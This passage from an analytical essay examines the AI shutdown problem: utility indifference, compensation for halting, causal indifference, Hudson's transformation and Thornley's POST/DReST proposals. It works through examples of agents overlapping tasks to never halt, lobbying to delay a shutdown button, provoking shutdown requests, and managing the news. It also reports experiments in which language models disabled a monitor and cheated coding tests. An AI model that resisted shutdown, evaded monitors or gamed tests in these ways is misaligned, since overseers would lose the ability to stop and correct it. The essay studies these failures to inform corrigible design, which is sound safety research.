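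This certainty has a drawback, because the agent also won't give up anything to remain able to shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. If leaving out this feature makes the ordinary work slightly easier, the agent leaves it out, however low U_S is for machinery that can't be stopped. For example, if the shortcut adds 0.01 points of ordinary utility and lowers the expected U_S by 1,000, the compensation f rises by 1,000.01, so the agent gains 0.01 points even if somebody presses the button.

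A utility-indifferent agent that is allowed to finish its tasks before halting has no reason to keep a task open as a precaution against a shutdown request, since it acts as if none will come. But it also has no incentive to keep its tasks short. If one 100-hour job is worth 0.01 points more than ten 10-hour jobs, the agent takes the 100-hour job, and a shutdown request an hour later may have to wait 99 hours.

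### Switching at the request

In the 2015 model, the agent switches from ordinary work to shutting down at a single moment. If the agent is allowed to finish its tasks first, the shutdown request and the halt happen at different times, so the designer has to decide at which of the two U_S replaces U_N.

If the agent switches to U_S when shutdown is requested, its behaviour during the grace period depends entirely on what U_S rewards. In the earlier example of the agent that copies archives, the request comes at hour 5 and the copy will be complete at hour 10. The table gives the agent's score for four courses of action under four invented definitions of U_S.

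| What U_S rewards | Drop the copy and halt at hour 5 | Finish it and halt at hour 10 | Start more copies and halt at hour 99 | Overlap copies for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for obeying the loosest clause | 0 | **10** | **10** | **10** |
| 10 points for having halted by hour 100 | **10** | **10** | **10** | 0 |
| 10 points, minus 1 for every hour before the halt | **10** | 5 | −84 | Falls without limit |
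| The same, minus 8 for a corrupted archive | 2 | **5** | −84 | Falls without limit |

If the clause is loose, rewarding the agent for obeying it achieves nothing, because the agent can forever start each new copy before the last one finishes without breaking the clause. It therefore has no reason to prefer halting at hour 10. If U_S also gave it a point for every completed archive, it would have a reason not to halt at all.

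A deadline stops the agent from overlapping tasks forever but gives it no reason to hurry. It may halt a little early if it sees a risk of missing the deadline. Otherwise it can fill the ninety hours with new copies or drop the current one, since U_S assigns both the same utility.

Rewarding a prompt halt removes the incentive to start new copies, because they only delay the halt. But it also gives the agent a reason to abandon the copy in progress, which the clause exists to prevent. The deduction for a corrupted archive corrects this only if it is large enough. With a deduction of 3 points instead of 8, the agent would finish a copy only if the copy had less than three hours left. And if the agent decides when a copy is complete, it can avoid the deductions for both delay and corruption by calling a half-made copy finished and halting at once.

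The last definition in the table does what a designer would want, but it requires a suitable deduction for every kind of unfinished task, and some kinds of damage are hard to foresee. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a different aim for U_S, which is to end current tasks with the least further impact and then become inactive. For the archive agent, that might mean deleting the partial copy and keeping the original, which takes minutes rather than hours. This aim avoids most of the problem of how long finishing may take, but only for tasks that the agent can safely abandon.

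Even a well-designed U_S takes effect only when someone requests shutdown. Because the agent gives U_S no weight before then, it may already have forty jobs open, each started for a tiny gain in ordinary work and each with ninety hours left to run. It would then have to either delay shutdown by ninety hours or abandon all forty jobs.

### Switching at the halt

A designer might prefer to keep U_N in force until the agent halts. The agent would then finish its tasks for the usual reward, and the designer wouldn't have to set a separate deduction for each kind of unfinished task. Without compensation, though, the agent would still have the same incentive to overlap tasks. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.99, working on one task at a time was worth 51.4 points, while overlapping tasks was worth 90, despite slowing the work by a tenth.

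Now suppose that the agent receives compensation whenever it halts, equal to what it could have expected to earn by carrying on from that gap. At full speed, one point per step for ever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points. There is still a 10% chance at each gap that a request is waiting, but a halt is now worth 100 points instead of nothing:

V_one = T + γ¹⁰ × (0.9 × V_one + 0.1 × 100)

With T = 9.56 and γ¹⁰ = 0.904, V_one is 100. Overlapping tasks is still worth 90, because an agent that never halts never receives the compensation. The agent therefore does better by working on one task at a time, and it halts at the first gap between tasks after a shutdown request.

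With compensation, the agent's patience no longer affects which strategy is better. For any discount factor γ, working on one task at a time is worth 1 / (1 − γ) points and overlapping tasks is worth 0.9 / (1 − γ), so the agent always loses a tenth of the value by overlapping. Without compensation, an agent with a discount factor above about 0.938 did better by overlapping.

This result depends on overlap being inefficient. Suppose instead that overlap makes the work more productive, earning the agent 1.1 points per step.

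| Points per step while overlapping | One task at a time, with compensation of 100 | Overlapping tasks | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **100** | 90 | Leaves gaps and halts when asked |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | Has no reason to prefer either |
| 1.1 | 100 | **110** | Overlaps its tasks and never halts |

A larger reward for halting doesn't solve this. The agent's best way to keep running is now worth 110 points, so a designer might offer 110 at the halt. Working on one task at a time would then be worth only about 105, because the agent would earn just 1 point per step until it halted. A reward large enough to make the agent prefer leaving gaps between tasks would have to exceed the value of continuing to run, and the agent would then have an incentive to get someone to shut it down.

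Compensation can make halting as good for the agent as continuing to work, but it gives the agent no reason to reach a halt. The safely interruptible learners described earlier had no such reason either.

Somebody also has to calculate the payment. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows why a fixed figure is risky, using a simulated agent that runs a car factory. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 point each. After six steps, people will press a button that stops petrol car production, and from then on each petrol car loses the agent 2 points. The agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the remaining effort to lobby for an earlier or later press. It lobbies for delay, and with enough influence it postpones the press for all 25 steps of the factory's lifetime.

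In Holtman's simulations, the lobbying stops if electric cars are worth exactly 2 points each after the press. At 1.5 points, the agent lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. If people chose the figure when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby over the figure instead. Holtman therefore programs the agent to calculate the balancing amount itself at that moment, a solution he credits to Armstrong.

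An error in this calculation can bring back the incentive to overlap. If the compensation at the halt is 95 points instead of 100, an agent that has received a request does better by overlapping whenever this slows its work by less than 5%. If the compensation is 105 points, the agent benefits from causing a request.

### Paying twice

A designer could easily combine the two approaches by mistake. In the 2015 formula, U_N stops counting when somebody presses the button, so the agent receives compensation instead of its ordinary reward. The mistake would be to give the agent compensation at the shutdown request and also let it keep earning its ordinary reward until the halt, to encourage it to finish its work.

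If a request arrives at the start of a ten-step task, the agent receives 100 points for all the work it is assumed to miss. It then completes the task and earns another 9.6, for a total of 109.6. Without a request, it would have had 100. It would therefore give up as much as 9.6 points to make someone ask it to shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming.

The gain is much larger if the clause is loosely worded, because the agent can collect its 100 points and then overlap its tasks forever, earning another 90 even at the slower rate. The compensation meant to make the agent indifferent to shutdown then gives it a reason to seek a shutdown request and to keep running after it receives one.

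The designer could try to correct this by compensating the agent only for the work it would have done after the halt. If the grace period lasts ten steps, that work is worth 0.904 × 100 = 90.4 points, which brings the total to 100 with the 9.6 points from the current task. But if the designer awards the 90.4 points at the request, assuming that the agent will halt ten steps later, the agent can keep them and overlap its tasks to earn another 90 points. The designer therefore has to withhold the compensation until the agent halts.

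In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) give the agent a compensatory reward just after it changes from one reward function to another. This reward equals the most the agent could have expected to get under the old function, minus what it expects to get under the new one. They prove that the agent then behaves optimally for the old function before the change and for the new one after it.

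One example is a robot that checks ages at the entrance to a concert and later serves drinks to anyone with a wristband. It earns points for every drink it serves to a wristband wearer, which gives it a reason to hand wristbands to everybody, including children. The corrective reward cancels whatever it would gain later from the extra wristbands, so it gives them only to people who look old enough and still serves the wearers afterwards.

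In the definition that Armstrong and O'Rourke use, the change comes at a set time. Under a finish-before-halting clause, the agent's schedule determines when it comes, or whether it comes at all. For his original proof, Armstrong recommended an event like a quantum measurement, whose probability the AI can't change. But the agent can create or avoid a gap between tasks by deciding when to start work.

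Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the agent has no incentive to keep the corrective payment, because it expects neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it from its own program. They suggest subtracting very slightly less for the new reward function, which would give the agent a small reason to keep the payment and probably wouldn't otherwise change its behaviour.

### Managing the news

The 2015 formula has a stranger fault, which Soares and colleagues illustrate with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 points of ordinary utility if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. It can either watch the toss or build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

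The agent expects 5 points if it only watches. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected U_N when the button is unpressed is 10. The formula gives the agent the same utility when the button is pressed, so it expects 10 points even if the coin lands tails. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. The agent acts as if it could prevent bad luck by promising to shut down whenever bad luck occurs. An agent that can't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people press the button for it. If its programmers tend to shut it down after events it rates highly, it also has a reason to change that tendency.

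An agent that controls the gaps between its tasks doesn't need a mechanical arm. Suppose a shutdown request is waiting and there is one more archive to copy. The archive is equally likely to be intact or damaged. Copying it is worth 10 points if it is intact and nothing if it is damaged. The agent finds out which just before it finishes its current task. If it halts, its compensation is the average value of carrying on, taken over only the cases where it carries on.

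The agent can then start the copy early if the archive is intact and leave a gap if it is damaged. Because it continues only when the archive is intact, it averages 10 points when it continues, and it also receives 10 points when it halts. If it always started the copy, it would expect 5. The agent therefore postpones the requested halt until it has no worthwhile task left. It may find an intact archive after every task for months, so it could keep running that long.

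If the agent always leaves a gap, the average is undefined, because there are no cases in which it carries on. Armstrong warned of this problem in 2010. An AI that becomes certain that one of the two outcomes won't happen has to divide zero by zero to calculate its compensation, which could cause errors.

### The counterfactual repair

Soares and colleagues suggested that the fault might disappear if the agent reasoned counterfactually. The agent would take the actual case and ask what would have happened if the button had not been pressed, rather than consider the cases in which nobody presses it. Nate Soares, under the username So8res, announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (2014), and two commenters, Karl and lackofcheese, worked out a repair along these lines.

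In their version, an agent that shuts down receives the best ordinary utility it could have achieved after the same action and observations. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent receives 0 points, because it would have received 0 after tails anyway. The arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points, the same as watching, so any effort spent building it is wasted. The calculation has to use the actual result of the coin toss. If it averaged over heads and tails again, the agent would receive 5 points after tails, and the arm would be worth 7.5.

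The repair also works in the archive example. An agent that halts before copying a damaged archive receives 0 points, and one that halts before copying an intact archive receives 10. Always halting, never halting and halting only after bad news are therefore all worth 5 points on average. But if starting early improves the work even slightly, the agent still prefers never to halt, because the repair changes only how it values bad news.

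Lackofcheese added a second change, which addresses the agent's neglect of its ability to shut down. The agent judges its actions before a request by the total

(1 − p) × U_N + p × U_S

where p is a fixed weight that doesn't depend on how likely a request is. Suppose p is 0.1, and a hundred-hour job gains the agent 0.01 points of U_N but lowers U_S by 5 points because a halt would take longer. The job gains 0.009 points on one side of the total and loses 0.5 on the other, so the agent chooses shorter jobs. Combined with a U_S that rewards prompt halts and makes suitable deductions for damage, this would give it a reason to keep its work easy to finish before a request and a reason to halt soon after one.

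Fixing the weight given to a button press would not be enough by itself. Arbital describes a design without the counterfactual repair, in which the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25%. In its example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. An agent that commits to pressing the button if the asteroid hits then reasons as if the chance of a hit had fallen to 25%.

Lackofcheese also saw that a fixed weight could fail when the stakes of the agent's ordinary work are high. An agent that thought it had to take over the world to save it might decide that building obedient subagents wasn't worth the risk of failure. Lackofcheese thought a well-designed U_S could prevent this by penalising large failures more heavily than small ones, so the solution again depends mostly on how U_S is defined.

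In the same discussion, Stuart Armstrong found a way to exploit a counterfactual version that So8res had proposed. Suppose somebody is certain to press the button, and an outsider offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 point of U_N now and gets 2 points back if its own program records the button as unpressed. Accepting means a certain loss of 1 point. But the agent calculates its compensation as if its program had recorded the button as unpressed, in which case the deal would have gained it 1 point, so it accepts. So8res agreed that this was a fault. He considered making the agent act as if outsiders couldn't respond to that record, but thought this would be hard to set up and inelegant.

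A later LessWrong post, *a shutdown problem proposal*, uses subagents that act as though nothing could cause the shutdown button to be pressed. The post warns of problems when someone else has predicted the agent's decision and acted on the prediction. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* suggests that some difficulty of this kind may be unavoidable. It argues that no agent can coherently and robustly satisfy both a weak form of indifference to shutdown and a requirement to choose sensibly between bets with the same probability of shutdown.

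Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, accept that utility indifference removes the incentive to influence shutdown instructions, but point out that it doesn't motivate an agent to maintain equipment it would need only for shutting down. The later, counterfactual version, which they call causal indifference, does motivate an agent to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building subagents that can't be shut down, but it doesn't motivate the agent to keep people properly informed. Such an agent might therefore know that its schedule has no gaps for the next year and have no reason to tell anyone.

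### When a slight gain decides the outcome

An agent compensated for halting leaves gaps between tasks if overlapping them earns even slightly fewer points, and never halts if overlapping them earns even slightly more. Working on one task at a time is worth 100 points, while overlapping tasks is worth 99.9 at 0.999 points per step and 100.1 at 1.001. A minor change in connection speed could be enough to switch the agent between these behaviors.

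*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows the same brittleness in a simple game between a person and an AI system that tries to learn what the person values. In one game in ten, a sign error in the system's reward function makes it misjudge which outcomes are good, and in half of those games the system can cause a loss of 50 points. The system obeys an order to shut down, but the order can reach it only in a "button state". If it shuts down there, it gets the reward it would have expected from carrying on.

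If the system loses even a trivial amount by avoiding the button state, it enters the state and the person can shut it down in time. But Carey thinks it is just as realistic that the system gains a trivial amount by avoiding the state, for example because it can use the button's hardware for something else. In that case, it avoids the state. The 5% chance of losing 50 points lowers the person's expected score by 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points they can gain at best, so no set of instructions gives them a positive expected score.

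A gap between tasks is a button state, and the agent avoids it by starting the next task before the current one ends. Carey treats a gain from avoiding the state as a possibility that designers can't rule out. When tasks overlap, this gain is often normal, because people run jobs in parallel to get more done.

Carey also considers setting the compensation equal to what the system would earn if it avoided shutdown altogether. The system would then be exactly indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown, and its choice would often be undefined. It could defer to a person whenever two options were tied. But its options would be tied wherever it could shut down, so it would have to ask for instructions constantly and would lose the autonomy that made it useful.

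This objection is weaker for a finish-before-halting clause if the agent can halt only after a genuine request. A rule that breaks ties in favour of halting would then not affect the agent's ordinary work. In the earlier table, the rule would make the agent halt when overlapping earned exactly 1 point per step, but would make no difference at 1.001.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Some researchers say they have fixed the faults of the 2015 design. Holtman claims that his agents, which calculate a balancing amount when somebody presses the button, meet all five of the 2015 conditions, including the one about subagents. His proofs cover a large set of settings without forces hostile enough to break the safety features. He also mentions a case from his later work in which an agent meets every condition but is still less willing to accept correction than people would want.

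*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result about agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. It shows that no single reward function meets all five conditions throughout a class of settings in which, among other things, the agent can shut itself down or permanently replace its rewards with a very high constant. The two results cover different settings, so they don't necessarily conflict.

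Hudson (2025) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that Holtman's balancing term has trouble when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself and its shutdown signals. In his example, an agent on a grid has to reach a target but must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button off its path disables the requests. The agent makes a detour to press the button if the designers forbid it to refuse a request, and goes back over the tile to trigger a request if they reward it for accepting one.

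Hudson lets the agent refuse any request without penalty, so it doesn't need the detour. As soon as the agent chooses an action, he gives it the reward it would expect in the long run if it took that action and refused all requests. It gets this reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for being willing to accept. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it goes straight to the target and accepts a request if one comes.

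Hudson gave three language models coding problems that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When they also knew that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of runs on average. When their instructions described the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1%. They still tried to cheat in about 92% of runs, so the change affected how they responded to being shut down but not how they approached the task.

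Hudson's method gives much the same results as compensation at the halt when tasks overlap. Suppose the agent could refuse every halt. Working on one task at a time would then be worth 100 points, and overlapping tasks would be worth 90 if that slowed the work or 110 if it improved the work. The agent leaves gaps between tasks in the first case and overlaps them in the second. The bonus doesn't change this, because the agent receives it for being willing to accept a halt, even if its schedule never allows one.

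Hudson acknowledges both parts of this problem. An agent may prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect of other actions, and his method doesn't discourage actions that block shutdown requests without lowering the agent's utility. He therefore recommends that designers make disrupting the shutdown mechanism lower the agent's utility at least slightly. That would be difficult when the agent disrupts the mechanism by working efficiently.

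The gap could be unnecessary because his agents have no incentive to avoid being interrupted partway through an action, so people could stop them in the middle of a task. But this works only if the clause allows the interruption, and the agent might then leave a beam hanging from the crane.

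## Agents with no preference about how long they run

Compensation for halting works by making two values exactly equal, so even a tiny gain from overlap can lead the agent to run forever. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) instead proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, so that no amount of extra output could make a longer run preferable to a shorter one.

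A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, from its first step to its shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before the shutdown. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". An agent that satisfies POST prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths. An archive agent of this kind would rather copy five archives in fifty hours than four in the same time, but would have no preference between either of these and copying forty archives in four hundred hours.

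### A missing preference is different from a tie

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when offered the two, and it lacks a preference between them if it picks at random.

Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is *indifferent* between two envelopes, each holding three dollar bills, will choose whichever one gains an extra dollar. Someone with a *preferential gap* stays undecided even when one option improves slightly. For example, a person torn between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown may still be torn if the accountant's salary rises a little.

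Utility indifference creates a tie that a small improvement to either option would break. Under POST, the agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, and no improvement to either one, however large, gives it a preference. No single utility function can represent such preferences, because it would have to assign a short run the same utility as each of two long runs, even when the agent prefers one of the long runs to the other. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete, which is how the proposal avoids Thornley's earlier theorems on the difficulty of shutdown.

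Philosophers have shown that agents with incomplete preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have had for free. An agent might fill in its missing preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it.

### From definite lengths to uncertain ones

An agent that chose at random between shutting down and continuing would be a poor safeguard. Thornley argues that capable agents won't face that choice, because every real action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. For example, one action might have a 99% chance of shutdown at the first step and a 1% chance at the second, while another has a 1% chance at the first and a 99% chance at the second. Both actions have the same two possible run lengths. He calls such options same-length lotteries, and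 the agent can have preferences between them.

He then adds a condition that he expects competent agents to meet. An agent with no preference among several results won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as a customer who likes every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally won't bribe the owner to bias the spin. Together these conditions imply *neutrality*, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths.

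In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a shutdown or resist it. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to run longer.

| Action | Paperclips on the shorter run | Paperclips on the longer run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

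An ordinary expected-utility maximiser resists shutdown in this case. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each possible run length. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips than resisting at both the shorter and the longer length, so it allows shutdown.

Neutrality doesn't settle the choice when one action does better on short runs and the other on long ones. For these cases, Thornley derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility among options of any single length, and that its preferences across lengths are consistent in certain ways. The difference from an ordinary maximiser is then

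ordinary maximiser: Σ p(l | a) × u_l(a)

Neutrality+: Σ u_l(a)

where l runs over the possible lengths, p(l | a) is the probability that action a leads to length l, and u_l(a) is the action's expected utility given that length. The second total leaves out the probabilities.

An agent with no preference about how long it runs doesn't have to treat all lengths as equally likely. Developers can give each length any fixed weight by scaling the utilities, for example by making a point on a ten-step run count twice as much as a point on a hundred-step run. The agent then plans as though it can't change those weights. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person might still save for old age, but would see no point in trying to live longer.

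### Overlap, one length at a time

This also applies to overlapping tasks if length is measured from when the agent starts to when it halts. An agent that works on one task at a time earns a point per step, as before, and overlapping tasks either slows the work by a tenth or improves it by a tenth.

| Steps before the halt | One task at a time | Overlap that slows the work | Overlap that improves the work |
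|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,100 |

A neutral agent rejects the slower kind of overlap because it would score fewer points at every run length, even if overlapping would let it run for a thousand steps instead of ten. It accepts the more productive kind because it would score more points at every length, but it may then never halt, as happened with compensation.

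Thornley argues that neutral agents will allow shutdown because resisting it nearly always takes time and computing power that they could spend on their work. Overlapping tasks are an exception, because the agent delays shutdown by doing the work itself. He describes a similar case, which he calls accidental resistance, in which an agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its shutdown button. He recommends several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. Under a loose finish-before-halting clause, extra buttons help only if at least one works without waiting for a gap between tasks.

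Overlap sometimes loses points on short runs and gains them on long ones. Suppose the archive agent must spend 2 points on a second connection before it can overlap its copies, and then earns an extra 0.1 points per step. It ends up 1 point worse off after ten steps and 8 points better off after a hundred. If these are the only possible lengths and the developers have weighted them at 90% and 10%, overlapping is worth −0.9 + 0.8 = −0.1 points, so the agent leaves gaps between copies. With weights of 80% and 20%, it is worth 0.8 points, so the agent overlaps the copies. Developers can't lower the weight of long runs without also making the agent less willing to give up points early for larger gains later.

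A neutral agent may even choose overlap that slows its work, if it can decide in advance to overlap tasks only when the next one is valuable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a shutdown request will be waiting at the next gap. One more archive remains, and as before it is equally likely to be intact and worth 10 points or damaged and worth nothing. If the agent always leaves the gap, it continues in 10% of cases and earns an average of 5 points in those. If it instead installs a program that starts the copy early whenever the archive is intact, it continues in all the intact cases and a tenth of the damaged ones, and earns an average of about 9.1 points when it continues. The program seems to improve long runs by 4.1 points, although it hasn't repaired any archives. If the agent gives the two lengths equal weight, it installs the program even if this loses 1 point on every run.

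Thornley accepts that his agents can manage the news in this way, but doubts that it will matter much, because the agent has to use resources to bind itself beforehand, and the way that uses the fewest will probably be easy for people to notice. These reasons are less reassuring here, because a program that starts jobs automatically takes few resources and looks like ordinary software.

### When overlap rules out an early halt

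If the agent's tasks overlapped perfectly, there would be no next gap at which it could halt. Its two options would then no longer make the same run lengths possible, so neutrality wouldn't apply. Thornley's conditions imply that the agent has no preference between options that share only some of their possible lengths. For example, it has no preference between a certain $3 on a one-step run and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of $2 on a one-step run and a one-third chance of $5 on a two-step run.

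An agent with no preference about how long it runs would therefore choose at random between leaving a gap between tasks and overlapping them perfectly, even if overlap slowed its work. If it chose with even odds each time it could leave a gap, it would start only one extra task on average after a shutdown request. But if it chose just once, with the same odds, between leaving gaps and permanently adopting a schedule without any, it would have a 50% chance of never shutting down.

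Thornley argues that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero. No later evidence could raise that probability, and the agent might accept a bet in which it lost everything if the length came about and gained nothing otherwise. The archive agent should therefore allow at least a tiny chance that a copy will crash and open a gap. Both options then make the same lengths possible, so the agent rejects overlap that loses points at every length. Even a one-in-a-million chance of an early halt is enough to give the agent this firm preference, but if it rounds that chance down to zero, it chooses at random.

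The agent also has to judge what would happen on very unlikely runs. Suppose a request is waiting at hour 10, and the agent considers leaving a gap between tasks then but still running until hour 20. If it imagines that the overseer has withdrawn the request, it expects twenty hours of work, compared with the equivalent of eighteen if it overlaps its tasks, so it has no reason to overlap them. But if it imagines that a fault has left it switched on and idle, it expects only ten hours of work, so overlapping looks better for a twenty-hour run. Thornley's theorem can't rule out the second case because it takes the agent's expectations as given.

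### Counting to the request or to the halt

In Thornley's earlier account, pressing the button shuts the agent down immediately, so a run has only one possible end point. In the 2025 paper, he suggests treating shutdown as the moment the agent receives a specific signal, because a neutral robot should still look after itself. If a collision with a car counted as the end of a run, the robot wouldn't give up anything to avoid it.

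In his example, a robot that collects litter can cross a busy road at once or wait. Crossing at once gives it a 50% chance of four useful steps and a 50% chance of none, for an average of two. Waiting wastes one step but guarantees three useful ones. The shutdown signal arrives at step 5 either way, so the two runs have the same length and the robot prefers to wait.

If an agent is allowed to finish its tasks before halting, measuring the length of its run only up to the shutdown request removes the protection against overlap. Suppose the archive agent receives a request at hour 5. It could then halt at hour 10 or copy archives forever, and both runs would count as five hours long. If the agent prefers more copies among runs of the same length, it prefers the endless run, even if overlap slows its work by a tenth.

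The designer therefore has to measure a run's length up to the moment the agent halts. To keep the robot careful near traffic, the designer can count only a stop that follows a genuine request as the end of the run, and treat a collision or a crash as a misfortune within it. The agent still has a reason to finish its current copy, because a run that ends at hour 10 with a complete archive is better than one of the same length without it.

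### Coins and a delay button

Thornley and colleagues used the coin grids described earlier to test whether training can produce this lack of preference. In their main example, the best coin the agent can usefully collect is worth 2 if the run has its default length and 3 if the agent lengthens the run by entering the cell with the delay button.

To keep the agent from always pressing the button, the researchers used a reward called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and each repetition of a length reduces what coins are worth on runs of that length. The reward for a coin on run number i is

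λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, and k is the number of available lengths. The coin's value is c, and m is the most that the agent could collect on a run of this length.

Thornley and colleagues set λ to 0.9. Suppose the agent has pressed the button on each of its first four runs. On the fifth, the best coin earns 0.9² = 0.81 if the agent presses the button again, but 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 if it doesn't. Alternating would earn the agent a high reward, but it can't remember earlier runs or tell which one it is on, so its best policy is to choose the length at random. The researchers prove that any policy that maximises this reward gets the highest possible score on both of their measures.

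The first measure, usefulness, is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, where "available" means available on a run of the length it chose. The second, neutrality, measures how random the choice of length is:

neutrality = −Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l)

When an agent chooses between two run lengths, the Shannon entropy of its choices is 0 bits if it always chooses the same one, about 0.47 bits if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 1 bit if it chooses each half the time.

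The agents trained on 2,048 series of 64 runs, or 131,072 runs in all, with a simple learning method that directly adjusts the probabilities of their actions. They learned to be both useful and neutral in this sense. They didn't need many more runs than agents with an ordinary reward to learn to collect coins effectively.

Pressing the delay button resembles starting another task because both are ordinary moves that prolong the run without disabling anything. But the button works only once and adds a fixed number of steps, while an agent can keep starting tasks. The run in the grid also ends when the time is up, not when somebody requests a shutdown, so the experiment can't show how an agent behaves after being asked to stop.

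The most important difference is that a new task produces something of value besides a longer run. Suppose a grid had a coin on the button's cell, and pressing the button only raised the chance of a long run from 1% to 99%. The agent would collect the extra coin whether the run turned out short or long, so a neutral agent would press the button every time. This weakness can't show up in the original grids, because there the button decides the length for certain.

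### Larger agents and language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to agents based on neural networks and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all the agents and models in situations that hadn't come up in training. The network agents learned by one of two standard methods, PPO or A2C. A2C is a demanding test because, as Thornley and colleagues report, A2C agents learned to resist shutdown in an earlier grid experiment by other researchers.

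| Measure | PPO | A2C | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness after DReST training | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neutrality after DReST training | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

According to Cullen and colleagues, the network agents scored 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) higher on usefulness than agents with an ordinary reward. The usefulness measure compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the agents collected more coins.

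Another test of the language models comes closer to overlap. Cullen and colleagues let the models give something up to influence when shutdown would happen, a choice neither model had been trained on. Before DReST training, Qwen made this choice with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. The training roughly halved both figures, to 0.30 and 0.23. Giving something up had been the most likely choice on 59% of prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama, and these shares fell to 1% and zero.

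A fully neutral agent would never give anything up to affect how long it runs, so both models are still far from neutral. How much this matters depends partly on how people run them. A model that always gives its most likely answer would almost never give something up, but one that samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities would still do so in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. An agent that stays running by starting each new task before the last one ends has to make that choice every time, so a moderate chance of making it each time would usually lead to a short delay.

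These results concern cases where an agent must give something up to influence how long it runs. They are not evidence that a DReST-trained model would leave a gap between tasks if overlapping them made its work better.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that this training makes agents worse at their work. He describes a grid where a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button, and the agent can collect both coins only on the longer run. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time, yet still gets the maximum score for usefulness. Thorstad adds that the loss can be arbitrarily large, because the neutral agent still chooses at random no matter how many coins the longer run offers.

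In the earlier example grid, an agent that always presses the button collects a coin worth 3, while a neutral agent, which chooses evenly, averages 2.5. If the better coin were worth 100, the first agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent would average 51. With two equally likely lengths, the neutral agent never loses more than half of the possible value, but with ten it could lose up to nine-tenths.

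Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to that of a tax dodger who notices that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. The tax dodger overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad also reports that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from everyday usefulness, which the expected number of coins captures better.

Thornley answers the part of the objection about random choice. Agents choose at random between definite run lengths in training, but they can have firm preferences in use, where every option leaves several lengths possible. They can also plan ahead. In his example, an agent can earn its user either $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. If it gives the two lengths equal weight, the first plan scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the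 second.

The tax dodger's mistake is harder to avoid, and Thornley himself gives an example. An agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of reaching that step if it works honestly, but only 1% if it steals. The user can therefore expect about $100 from honest work and $3 from theft. A neutral agent steals anyway, because theft earns $1 more than honest work whether or not the agent reaches the next step.

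Once an overseer has asked an agent to stop, the overseer wants part of what Thorstad counts as a loss. An archive agent that sees no value in running another thousand hours gives up a thousand hours of copying, and the person who asked it to stop has already accepted that. But the loss is real before any request, when the agent won't try to prevent an avoidable shutdown, such as one caused by a careless error that alarms its owners.

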